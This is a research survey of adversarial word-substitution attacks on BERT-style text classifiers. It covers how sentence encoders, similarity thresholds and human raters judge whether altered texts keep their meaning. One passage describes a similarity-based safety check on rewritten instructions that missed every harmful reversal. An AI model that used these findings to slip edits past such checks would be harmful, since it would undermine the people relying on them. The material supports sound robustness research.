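| SNLI hypotheses with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

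PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) includes pairs of sentences that share most of their words but are not paraphrases, such as "flights from London to Paris" and "flights from Paris to London". For the SNLI test, Morris took 1,000 hypotheses and replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in each with either synonyms or antonyms. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) did better than BERTScore on the Quora questions, but BERTScore did better on PAWS and SNLI, the two tests that resemble an attack.

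Morris suggests that BERTScore judges changes of one or two words better than USE does, while USE is better with larger changes. The antonym attack required three changes, so if he is right, the ACCS comparison covered only changes that favor USE. TextFooler changes about one and a half words in an average SNLI hypothesis, so the paraphrase tests are closer to real attacks on that dataset. But an AUC between 0.6 and 0.71 is poor for either model.

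### Good paraphrases with low scores

Encoders also give low scores to good paraphrases. In an example from Cao, people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", at 0.96 out of 1. The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original but gave a negated version of the original 0.94, so no threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the negation. Of the nine encoders Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally.

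This mistake makes an attack discard valid adversarial texts, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. It probably matters most for attacks that rephrase whole sentences, because word-substitution attacks keep most of the original wording and rarely produce a paraphrase as different as the one about polar bears.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) measured how often sentence encoders rate an altered sentence as more similar to the original than a real paraphrase. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and turns the result back into a sentence. They kept a new sentence only if an entailment model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

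Across 29 encoders, the altered sentence scored at least as high as the real paraphrase in 31% of antonym cases and 29% of negation cases. The rate was 21% for swapped roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger", and only 9% when a word was replaced with a more general one, such as "snake" with "animal".

The results depended heavily on how many words the real paraphrase shared with the original. On paraphrases from PAWS, which share most of their words, many encoders scored above 0.9 on Li and colleagues' combined measure of accuracy and AUC. On paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which share far fewer, the best encoder scored 0.80. One of the weakest, a compact model called distiluse-base-v2 that was trained to imitate a multilingual version of USE, scored 0.95 on PAWS but 0.44 on the ChatGPT paraphrases.

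### Negation in newer encoders

Newer encoders handle negation better, but many still make frequent mistakes. Cao tested them in two ways. The first test required an encoder to score a real paraphrase above a simple negation. The second used SemAntoNeg, a benchmark that gives three candidates for each sentence, only one of which has the same meaning. Its sentences combine negations with antonyms, so an encoder has to recognise, for instance, that "the soup was hot" is closer in meaning to "the soup was not cold" than to "the soup was not hot". Random guessing would score 50% on the first test and 33% on the second.

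| Encoder | Paraphrase above negation | SemAntoNeg |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (older baseline) | 71% | 31% |
| all-roBERTa-large-v1 (older baseline) | 74% | 35% |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 79% | 47% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 80% | 65% |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84% | 66% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 76% | 69% |

Cao also ran SemAntoNeg on three encoders built from large language models. The best, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, got 82% right, but the other two got 55% and 59%, no better than many far smaller encoders.

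Michail and colleagues also found in 2026 that larger encoders aren't always better. Qwen3-Embedding chose the faithful English version 69% of the time with 0.6 billion parameters and 80% with 8 billion, where guessing gives 50%. LaBSE, an older and much smaller model trained to match translations, reached 88%. Its advantage may be specific to comparisons across languages, since it was only middling in Li and colleagues' English test.

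Michail and colleagues found negation the easiest of their four kinds of change for encoders to detect, whereas Li and colleagues found it among the hardest. The design of the tests may explain the difference. Li and colleagues compared the altered sentence with the English original, so the words they shared raised its similarity score. Michail and colleagues compared both the original and the altered sentence with a text in another language, so the altered sentence didn't have this advantage.

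### Shared wording and shared meaning

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested the effect of shared words. Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly all of them. Frias first compared reversals that kept most of the words with paraphrases that kept few. In 13 of 18 comparisons, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every paraphrase did. Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two strongest encoders, from the bge and mxbai families, now separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90.

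Good and bad edits in a word-substitution attack both keep most of the original words, so the comparison with equal overlap is the relevant one. It suggests that a current encoder could filter edits better than USE, which had an AUC of about 0.6 on PAWS and on the SNLI swaps. The evidence is limited because each comparison had only ten pairs of each kind. The confidence interval for the score of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

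The choice of encoder also matters. Frias examined a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and is meant to flag changes in meaning. The check used the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and accepted any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.60. It missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped because the scores overlapped, with faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99 and harmful ones between 0.83 and nearly 1.

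An encoder with an AUC of 0.90 still scores a reversal as more similar than a paraphrase in one of every ten comparisons, and an attack can exploit these errors. TextFooler tries up to 50 candidates for each word, so it has many chances to find a bad edit that passes. None of these tests ran the newer encoders inside an attack, so they don't measure the effect of this repeated search.

### Retraining and re-weighting

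*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* tries to repair encoders by training them further on sets of contrasting sentences written by a large language model. Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the entries of its vectors that best distinguish negations from paraphrases.

In an invented example, each sentence vector has three entries. The first reflects the topic, the second whether the sentence affirms or denies something, and the third its wording. The original is (4, 1, 0), a paraphrase is (4, 1, 3) and a negation is (4, −1, 0). The negation has a higher cosine similarity to the original (0.88) than the paraphrase does (0.81). Doubling the second entry in all three vectors lowers the negation's similarity to 0.60 and raises the paraphrase's to 0.83. Real vectors don't separate these features so neatly, so Cao estimates from training examples how much each entry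 helps.

Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg training examples raised the average accuracy of the eight newer BERT-sized encoders on that benchmark from 59% to 74%, and that of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct from 82% to 87%. Weights learned from simple negations added only about two percentage points on SemAntoNeg.

Frias also found that attempts to fix the problem worked much less well on new data. He combined cosine similarity with a measure of word overlap to decide whether a rewrite was faithful to the original. The combined measure had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one collection but only 0.53, barely better than guessing, on another from a separate writing session.

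## What human readers say about the altered texts

Sentence encoders often give a text with reversed meaning as high a similarity score as one that keeps its meaning, so human readers are needed to judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning and correct label. Most attack papers used only a few readers. Of the twelve papers on word-based attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues list, nine used between 2 and 20 people, one omits the number of participants, and two include no human test.

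Jin and colleagues had two people judge TextFooler's texts. Morris and colleagues later showed crowd workers texts from TextFooler and from the 2018 genetic attack, and Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger survey covering nine attacks. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers to remove faulty texts from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial texts. Two recent tests are smaller. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) includes human ratings of one attack on misinformation classifiers, and Guo and colleagues asked volunteers about five label-only attacks.

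| Study | Readers | Altered texts | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2 per task | TextFooler, 100 each from MR and SNLI | Which class? | Same class as the original: 92% (MR), 85% (SNLI) |
| Jin and colleagues | 2 per task | The same | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar? | 0.91 (MR) and 0.86 (SNLI) out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | 10 per text | 100 per attack and dataset | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 (TextFooler) and 2.70 (genetic attack) out of 5 |
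| Morris and colleagues | 10 per text | TextFooler, MR | Real or computer-altered? | 69.2% of answers correct |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 in total | Nine attacks on MR, IMDB and Yelp | Positive or negative? | Dataset's label: 71.9% (originals 88.8%) |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 in total | The same | Human-written or computer-altered? | "Altered": 60.3% (originals 21.4%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 per text | Several attacks on five tasks | Which class? | About 50–70% of the texts rejected |
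| *BeamAttack* | Not stated | One attack, one dataset | Meaning preserved, changed or nonsensical? | 7%, 63% and 30% |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 in total | Five attacks, 50 originals each from MR and IMDB | Positive or negative? | Correct: 63–70% (MR), 64–91% (IMDB) |

### "Similar" and "same meaning"

The judges in Jin and colleagues' test were native English speakers with a university education who had passed a trial batch. They rated each altered sentence as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). An average of 0.91 could mean that they rated 91% of the sentences similar and 9% dissimilar, or 82% similar and 18% ambiguous.

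Morris and colleagues thought that asking about similarity made the attacks look more successful than they were. They showed crowd workers the original and altered passages side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. They then asked them to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They propose 4, "agree", as the minimum for meaning preservation. TextFooler averaged 3.28, which is closest to "not sure", while their own stricter version of it roughly reached 4.

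TextFooler scored 3.37 on MR alone. Rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, that is (3.37 − 1)/4 = 0.59, compared with 0.91 from Jin and colleagues' judges.

One of TextFooler's edits suggests why readers might answer differently when asked whether two texts are similar and whether they mean the same thing. A review said that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The altered version says that they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the full sentence's 13 words are unchanged, so a reader could reasonably call the two versions similar but could hardly say that they mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues warn that, for this reason, synonym attacks are favoured by a ready-made form on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". People asked about similarity may therefore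 make the same mistake as a sentence encoder and give high ratings for shared wording.

Neither group asked the same readers both questions about the same texts, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Jin and colleagues used two volunteers instead of a crowd, offered them three answers instead of five, and did not report highlighting the changes. Their MR texts also came from an attack on an older network, which TextFooler fooled with slightly fewer changes than it needed for BERT.

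Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked readers whether the altered texts kept their meaning, and scored the answers "no", "somehow", "almost" and "yes" from 1 to 4. TextFooler averaged 2.47, which is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is much closer to Morris and colleagues' result than to Jin and colleagues', which supports the explanation based on wording.

Readers also disagree about whether a text keeps its meaning. In Morris and colleagues' test, the most popular of the five answers got an average of only 5.09 votes out of ten.

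Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack because it uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). But the genetic attack also changed nearly three times as many words in Jin and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, which could lower its rating regardless of the encoder.

### Whether readers still see the correct label

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 178 participants through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through the paid survey platform Prolific. They used TextAttack to run nine attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers and kept texts of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. In the questionnaire, the researchers explained that a program might have replaced some words but did not hint that the replacements were meant to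 be synonyms.

Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals. The attacks account for the difference, about 17 percentage points, but the researchers attribute the full 28.14% to them. Participants may have disagreed with the labels on the originals because some reviews are ambiguous or because some readers were careless.

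The share of reviews that the attacks really reversed may be a little higher, because a careless reader of a reversed review can give the original label by accident. Let f be the share of reversed reviews, and suppose readers make mistakes 11.2% of the time whether or not a review is reversed. Then

0.112 × (1 − f) + 0.888 × f = 0.281,

which gives f ≈ 0.22. This treats every altered review as clearly positive or clearly negative, which many are not.

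Readers labelled TextFooler's texts correctly 85.9% of the time, much better than the average. The difference from the originals is small enough to be due to chance, though with 192 answers, a real drop of up to about eight points would also fit the data. The large survey therefore broadly agrees with Jin and colleagues' figure of 92% for label preservation in short reviews. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Jin and colleagues compared people's labels for the altered and original texts, while the survey compared people's labels with the dataset's.

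Weak English does not explain the readers' mistakes. Native or bilingual speakers correctly labeled 70.7% of the altered texts, compared with 72.6% for people with professional proficiency and 72.4% for people with limited proficiency.

### Whether readers notice the editing

Participants flagged 60.33% of the altered texts as computer-altered. They also flagged 21.43% of the originals, so a flag alone does not show that a reader detected an edit.

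Morris and colleagues had already found almost the same pattern. Their crowd workers gave 1,000 answers about TextFooler's MR texts and 1,000 about originals, flagging 57.0% of the altered texts and 18.6% of the originals, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. Dyrmishi and colleagues' larger survey has an accuracy of 69.4% if its altered and original texts are weighted equally. Dyrmishi and colleagues contrast their findings with the optimism of earlier, smaller studies. The contrast is fair for tests such as Jin and colleagues', but on this measure the survey confirms what Morris and colleagues found.

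An accuracy of 69% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but readers still miss many edits. In Morris and colleagues' test, they judged altered texts to be real 43% of the time. Whether that is good enough for an attacker depends on what happens when a reader becomes suspicious.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants which words the program had changed. Participants found 45.28% of the altered words in texts they had flagged, and 52.38% in a separate task where they knew how many words to pick. Picking that many words at random would have found roughly a quarter of them, because the program had changed about a quarter of the words in these texts.

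Participants were much more likely to suspect a text when its meaning was unclear. They rated each text's clarity from 1 ("not clear") to 4 ("very clear"), and the altered texts averaged 2.60, compared with 3.44 for the originals. They flagged 86.8% of the altered texts they rated 1 but only 25.5% of those they rated 4, which was little more than the rate for originals overall.

The survey probably makes typical attacks look more conspicuous than they are. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately chose texts with different percentages of words changed, up to 40%. As a result, 78% of the answers about TextFooler were about texts with more than 20% of their words changed. When TextFooler attacks BERT on MR sentences, it changes 16.7% of the words on average.

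### Grammar results that may be reversed

Jin and colleagues' judges noticed little damage to grammar. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave original MR sentences an average of 4.22 and altered ones 4.01. On SNLI, the averages were 4.50 and 4.27. The judges saw the original and altered texts shuffled together, so they were not looking for new errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants both versions and asked whether the altered one introduced errors. Participants said it did for 40.6% of the texts. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, which fits the earlier evidence that it misses many errors.

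Dyrmishi and colleagues' other grammar results are strange. They report that participants were more suspicious of altered texts without grammar errors (73.0% flagged) than of those with errors (44.6%). They also report that participants saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, although LanguageTool found more. The attacks that seemed to produce the most errors when participants read the texts alone tended to show the fewest new errors when participants compared the texts with the originals. CLARE had the most errors when its texts were read alone (53.8% of them) and the fewest new errors in the comparison (16.4%), while BERT-Attack had the fewest alone (23.7%) and the most in the comparison (55.4%). Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.91.

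A mistake in coding the answers would explain all of this. For texts shown on their own, the questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" A "yes" means that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis counted each "yes" as a report of an error, the results are reversed. The corrected results would show that participants were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, saw more errors in heavily edited ones and ranked the attacks in much the same order in both settings.

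If so, the 38.9% of altered texts reported to have errors are the ones participants found grammatical, and the paper is wrong to conclude that grammar errors do not help explain suspicion. This is an inference from the wording and the pattern of results, but Dyrmishi and colleagues published the answers, so others can check it.

### The number of changed words

Texts with more changed words aroused more suspicion, were less clear and kept less of the original meaning. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether participants gave the correct label.

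This is plausible for sentiment, because replacing one decisive adjective can reverse a review, while replacing ten other words may not change its verdict. Attacks may also hide a correlation because they stop once they fool the classifier. A first edit that happens to reverse the review usually does fool it, so some texts with very few changes have the wrong label for human readers too.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Ten volunteers labelled texts from five label-only attacks on BERT, all made from the same 50 originals per dataset. They were least accurate on texts from HLA, the genetic attack, which changed the most words, and most accurate on texts from LBA, Guo and colleagues' own attack, which changed the fewest.

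| Attack | MR: words changed | MR: correct labels | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 27.2% | 62.8% | 19.9% | 64.4% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 67.5% | 10.9% | 86.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12.4% | 70.4% | 3.9% | 90.6% |

(The shares of changed words come from Guo and colleagues' main experiment with the same limit on queries, so they may differ slightly for these 50 texts.)

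The differences on MR are too small to rank the attacks, because with only 50 texts each score has a standard error of up to about seven points. HLA's low score on IMDB is clearer, since the other four attacks all scored above 86%. Readers gave almost three in ten of LBA's MR sentences the wrong label, though Guo and colleagues take LBA's first place as confirmation that it preserves meaning. The results do not include the volunteers' accuracy on the original texts, so it is unknown how many of these errors the attack caused.

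### Replacement words or the sentence encoder

The nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey differ greatly in how well they preserve the label. Three of them have not come up earlier in this report. FGA is a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack, and IGA is another genetic attack that builds on it. PSO moves a "swarm" of candidate texts through the possible edits and takes its replacement words from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic components.

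| Attack | Source of replacement words | Check on the whole sentence | Correct labels | Flagged as altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Word vectors | None | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Word vectors | Averaged word vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | USE | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Word vectors | None | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
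| PWWS | WordNet | None | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | USE, very lenient | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | USE, strict | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | USE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Participants labeled the BAE and CLARE texts correctly barely more often than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. They rated these texts slightly clearer than the average altered text and flagged them less often, but gave them the lowest scores for meaning preservation. Many of these texts are probably readable reviews that express the opposite opinion from the original.

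Whether an altered text keeps its label seems to depend more on the source of the replacement words than on the sentence encoder. All four attacks that use word vectors scored above 84%, though TextFooler is the only one of the four that uses a trained sentence encoder. BAE and CLARE both use one and scored lowest. This agrees with the earlier evidence that counter-fitted embeddings supply few antonyms and that USE can't reliably reject antonyms.

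This remains an inference, because the attacks differ in several other ways. FGA and IGA can change at most 20% of the words, while the survey includes texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed. That limit is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since TextFooler and the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues preserve the label equally well without it. CLARE can also insert and merge words, and the attacks use different searches, part-of-speech filters and word-vector thresholds.

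Each attack also succeeds on a different set of texts, and the survey includes only successes. A strict encoder might lower the share of correct labels among them. If it rejects many harmless but unusual synonyms and accepts fluent antonyms, the attack fails on many texts it could have altered harmlessly, and a larger share of its remaining successes actually reverse the meaning. An experiment could test this by keeping the search and the texts fixed and varying the source and the encoder separately.

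Guo and colleagues' results are another reason not to judge an attack only by the source of its replacement words. Their five attacks all substitute synonyms and set no minimum sentence similarity, yet readers correctly labelled only 63–70% of the altered MR texts. The attacks' random first replacements may do more damage than TextFooler's targeted edits. The study has no baseline, so these figures are hard to compare with the 84–88% in the larger survey.

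### Tasks other than sentiment

Labels may be harder to preserve in tasks where a small change of meaning alters the answer. In Jin and colleagues' test, agreement was 92% on film reviews and 85% on SNLI. In one error they mention, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from five tasks: sentiment, duplicate questions and three kinds of inference between sentences. They conclude that around 90% of the texts generated by attacks either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Two automatic filters, rather than human judgement, account for much of that 90%. One kept only texts that fooled all three of the models used to create them. The other, applied to word-level attacks, removed texts with more than 15% of their words changed. Together the filters removed 60–80% of the texts, mostly before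 anyone had read them.

Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text. They had practised on 20 ordinary examples and got at least 85% right. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of the five workers chose its original label. About 30–40% of the texts failed because fewer than four workers agreed, and another 20–30% because the majority chose a different label.

Suppose an attack produces 100 texts and the automatic filters remove 70. With percentages in the middle of the ranges, human readers reject about 18 of the remaining 30, or 60% of the texts they see. Across the full ranges, that share is between 50% and 70%. The total loss is 88%, in line with the headline figure, but most of it comes from the filters.

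Even that share is not a clean measure of damage. Requiring four votes out of five is strict. If each worker independently labels originals correctly 89% of the time, roughly the rate in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the chance of at least four correct votes is

0.89⁵ + 5 × 0.89⁴ × 0.11 ≈ 0.90.

About one in ten originals would therefore fail the test unedited. The first automatic filter may also have made the human results look worse. An edit that really reverses a review should change all three models' labels, so the texts that do change all three probably include an unusually large share of real reversals.

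Wang and colleagues measured agreement among readers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Before the human filter, kappa for film-review texts was 0.20 for TextFooler and 0.50 for TextBugger, an attack that misspells words. TextBugger had the highest agreement of the word-level attacks on all five tasks. If every reader had the same chance p of labelling any text correctly, and the two classes were equally common, kappa would be (2p − 1)². By that rough conversion, readers were right about 72% of the time for TextFooler and 85% for TextBugger. A misspelling looks less natural than a synonym, but readers can usually recover the original word.

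Passing the filter guarantees agreement about the class, but not that the meaning is preserved. One AdvGLUE example replaces "influenced" with "infected", so the altered question reads as being about which people you have never met "have infected your life the most". Its correct label is still "duplicate" when paired with another question about influence.

The lowest ratings for meaning come from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Human judges rated 7% of the altered texts as preserving the original meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsense. The paper suggests that the masked language model supplied antonyms and other words with different meanings, and that deleting words made some texts ungrammatical. These ratings are a poor guide to attacks in general because they were the lowest of any team in that round of evaluation,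 all the texts came from one dataset, and 96% of the texts targeted a classifier already trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the program to make more drastic edits.

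## What stricter limits do to attack success and to defences

Researchers can tighten an attack's limits until readers accept the texts it produces. Morris and colleagues did this with TextFooler, whose texts had averaged only 3.28 out of 5 for meaning preservation. They used surveys to choose stricter similarity thresholds for word and sentence vectors, and added the grammar checker LanguageTool. The new attack, TFAdjusted, preserved meaning much better but seldom fooled the classifier.

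### How readers set the thresholds

To choose the word threshold, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of words and asked whether "replacing the first word with the second preserves the meaning of a sentence". They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings, compared the average ratings, and chose a minimum cosine of 0.9. This allows an angle of about 26 degrees between the two word vectors, compared with 60 degrees in TextFooler's released code.

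To choose the sentence threshold, they kept the word threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack with five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99. For each setting, ten workers rated how well each of 100 altered texts preserved the original meaning, using the five-point scale. At 0.98, the average rating reached "agree".

This procedure tested the sentence threshold only on texts whose replacement words had already passed the word threshold, so it does not show that a sentence threshold of 0.98 would preserve meaning on its own. An average of 4 also doesn't mean that every text meets the standard of 4, since half the texts could score 4.6 and half 3.4.

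### Which encoder the 0.98 belongs to

The paper and its code repository give different encoders for the sentence scores. The paper's appendix describes a BERT encoder fine-tuned first on entailment data and then on the STS Benchmark, but the description of Morris and colleagues' repository lists 0.98 as a threshold for the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

The appendix is probably right, because it gives the encoder's training data and the caption of its results plot also names BERT. The recipe file that loads the encoder could confirm this.

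The difference matters because two encoders can give the same edit very different scores. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of 11.5 degrees with any encoder, but how much rewording fits within that angle depends on the encoder. If the appendix is right, no reader in the survey judged texts that USE had filtered at 0.98, so the survey's ratings don't support that threshold for USE. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends thresholds based on human evaluation, which means repeating the survey for each encoder.

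The encoder may also affect which kinds of edit pass the similarity check. In Chiang and Lee's test, encoders fine-tuned on the STS Benchmark penalised antonyms more than USE did, so a BERT encoder with similar training might reject more edits that reverse meaning than TextFooler's USE check does.

### Better texts and far fewer of them

Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on BERT classifiers and had people rate the texts from the three review datasets.

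| | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 | – | – |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The average rating rose above 4 on MR and IMDB and to just under 4 on Yelp. Readers also found TFAdjusted's edits harder to notice. On MR, they correctly distinguished altered texts from originals 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler, where guessing would give 50%. LanguageTool found no new errors in TFAdjusted's texts because the attack discards any text in which LanguageTool finds one.

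The two sets of ratings come from different original texts, because people rated only successful attacks and TFAdjusted succeeded on far fewer texts. The classifier may have already had low confidence on those few, so that one mild edit was enough to change the label.

One example fits this explanation. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR sentences, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. The sentence on which both succeeded says a film has "some clever bits" but is "only partly satisfying". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "traits". The classifier was only 60.8% confident that the original was negative, and after TFAdjusted's change it was 56.9% confident that the sentence was positive.

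The other examples suggest that the stricter limits exclude both bad and acceptable edits. TFAdjusted failed on two review sentences that TextFooler had edited. In one, TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which arguably reverses the criticism. In the other, it had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which moved the classifier from 99.1% confidence in "negative" to 86.6% in "positive". "Presentable" is slightly odd, but it is about as faint a compliment as "passable".

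### Which limit stops the attacks

Morris and colleagues then removed one of TFAdjusted's three limits at a time and repeated the attack. The table gives the success rates. (For MultiNLI with all the limits, the paper gives 14.3% here and 14.8% in the main results.)

| Limits | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
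| No sentence check | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word-vector check | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word-vector threshold stops the most attacks. Without it, the success rate on IMDB is 87.1%, slightly higher than the original TextFooler's 85.0%, so requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 does little by itself to restrict attacks on long reviews. This may be partly because one word has little effect on the vector of a long text, and success recovers much less on the short sentences of MR. But it returns to 69.8% on SNLI, whose texts are even shorter, perhaps because small changes of meaning flip an entailment label more easily than a sentiment label.

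Nobody rated the texts that these partial versions produced, so the test shows which limit blocks the most attacks but not which blocks the most bad edits. The extra attacks that succeeded without the word-vector check may mostly have reversed the meaning, or they may mostly have been harmless rewordings.

The word-vector check has such a large effect because it leaves few replacements to choose from. *Don't Search for a Search Method* reports that the 65,713 words in the counter-fitted embeddings have an average of 0.72 neighbours each at a cosine of 0.9 or higher. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the words (0.72/2.63) have any permitted replacement. TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements for each word. In Chiang and Lee's count, many of the replacements TFAdjusted made were only other forms of the same word.

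### Greedy and genetic search under equal limits

TextFooler and the 2018 genetic attack used different limits as well as different searches, so TextFooler's apparent advantage could have come from either or both. Morris and colleagues separated the two effects by running both searches with the same limits against BERT on the MR dataset.

| Limits | Search | Success | Words changed | Average queries |
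|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

(The paper gives TextFooler's success rate on MR as 91.1% in this comparison and 86.6% in the earlier one.)

The genetic search succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler with either set of limits, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser limits. Changing the limits moves the success rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for changing the search. With about 1,000 texts, the two lower success rates, 10.6% and 12.0%, each have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The genetic search also needs at least 40 times as many queries.

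*Don't Search for a Search Method* extends the comparison to more search methods, including random choice. Its strict setting requires a word cosine and a BERTScore of at least 0.9, and the same part of speech. Its loose setting removes all these limits and uses the 50 nearest neighbours of each word. The table gives results for BERT on MR. The beam search keeps eight partly edited texts at each step.

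| Search | Success, strict | Queries, strict | Success, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, all positions | 20.6% | 35 | 100% |
| Beam | 21.8% | 175 | 100% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% |
| Genetic | 19.4% | 2,659 | 99.6% |
| Random, one pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% |
| Random, repeated passes | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% |

Under the strict limits, a single random pass achieves more than half the success rate of the best search, and repeated random passes come close to the best search's rate. Repeated passes can change the same word more than once, which the other searches cannot do. Still, with so few permitted words, a clever search has little room to improve on a random one.

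### Rating one swap at a time

Morris and colleagues asked people about whole texts, but a reader comparing two long texts that differ in a few words may not look closely at the differences. Hauser and colleagues therefore asked about individual word replacements.

Hauser and colleagues took 100 replacements from each of four attacks and showed crowd workers only the old and new words. They showed another 100 from each attack in 11-word extracts with the change highlighted. Ten workers rated each word pair, from 1 ("strongly disagree" that the meaning is preserved) to 7 ("strongly agree"). In a trial run, many workers agreed that pairs such as "good" and "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers added a note that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing. They also included test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who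 gave strange answers to them.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

On this scale, 4 is neutral and 5 means "somewhat agree", so even TextFooler's average replacement rates below neutral. PWWS's rating drops by more than a point when readers see the context, which would be expected if it often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE has by far the strictest USE threshold of the four attacks and the lowest ratings.

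Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid, meaning an average rating of at least 5. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements, they estimate the share of valid texts as

p(1) · q + p(2) · q² + p(3) · q³ + …

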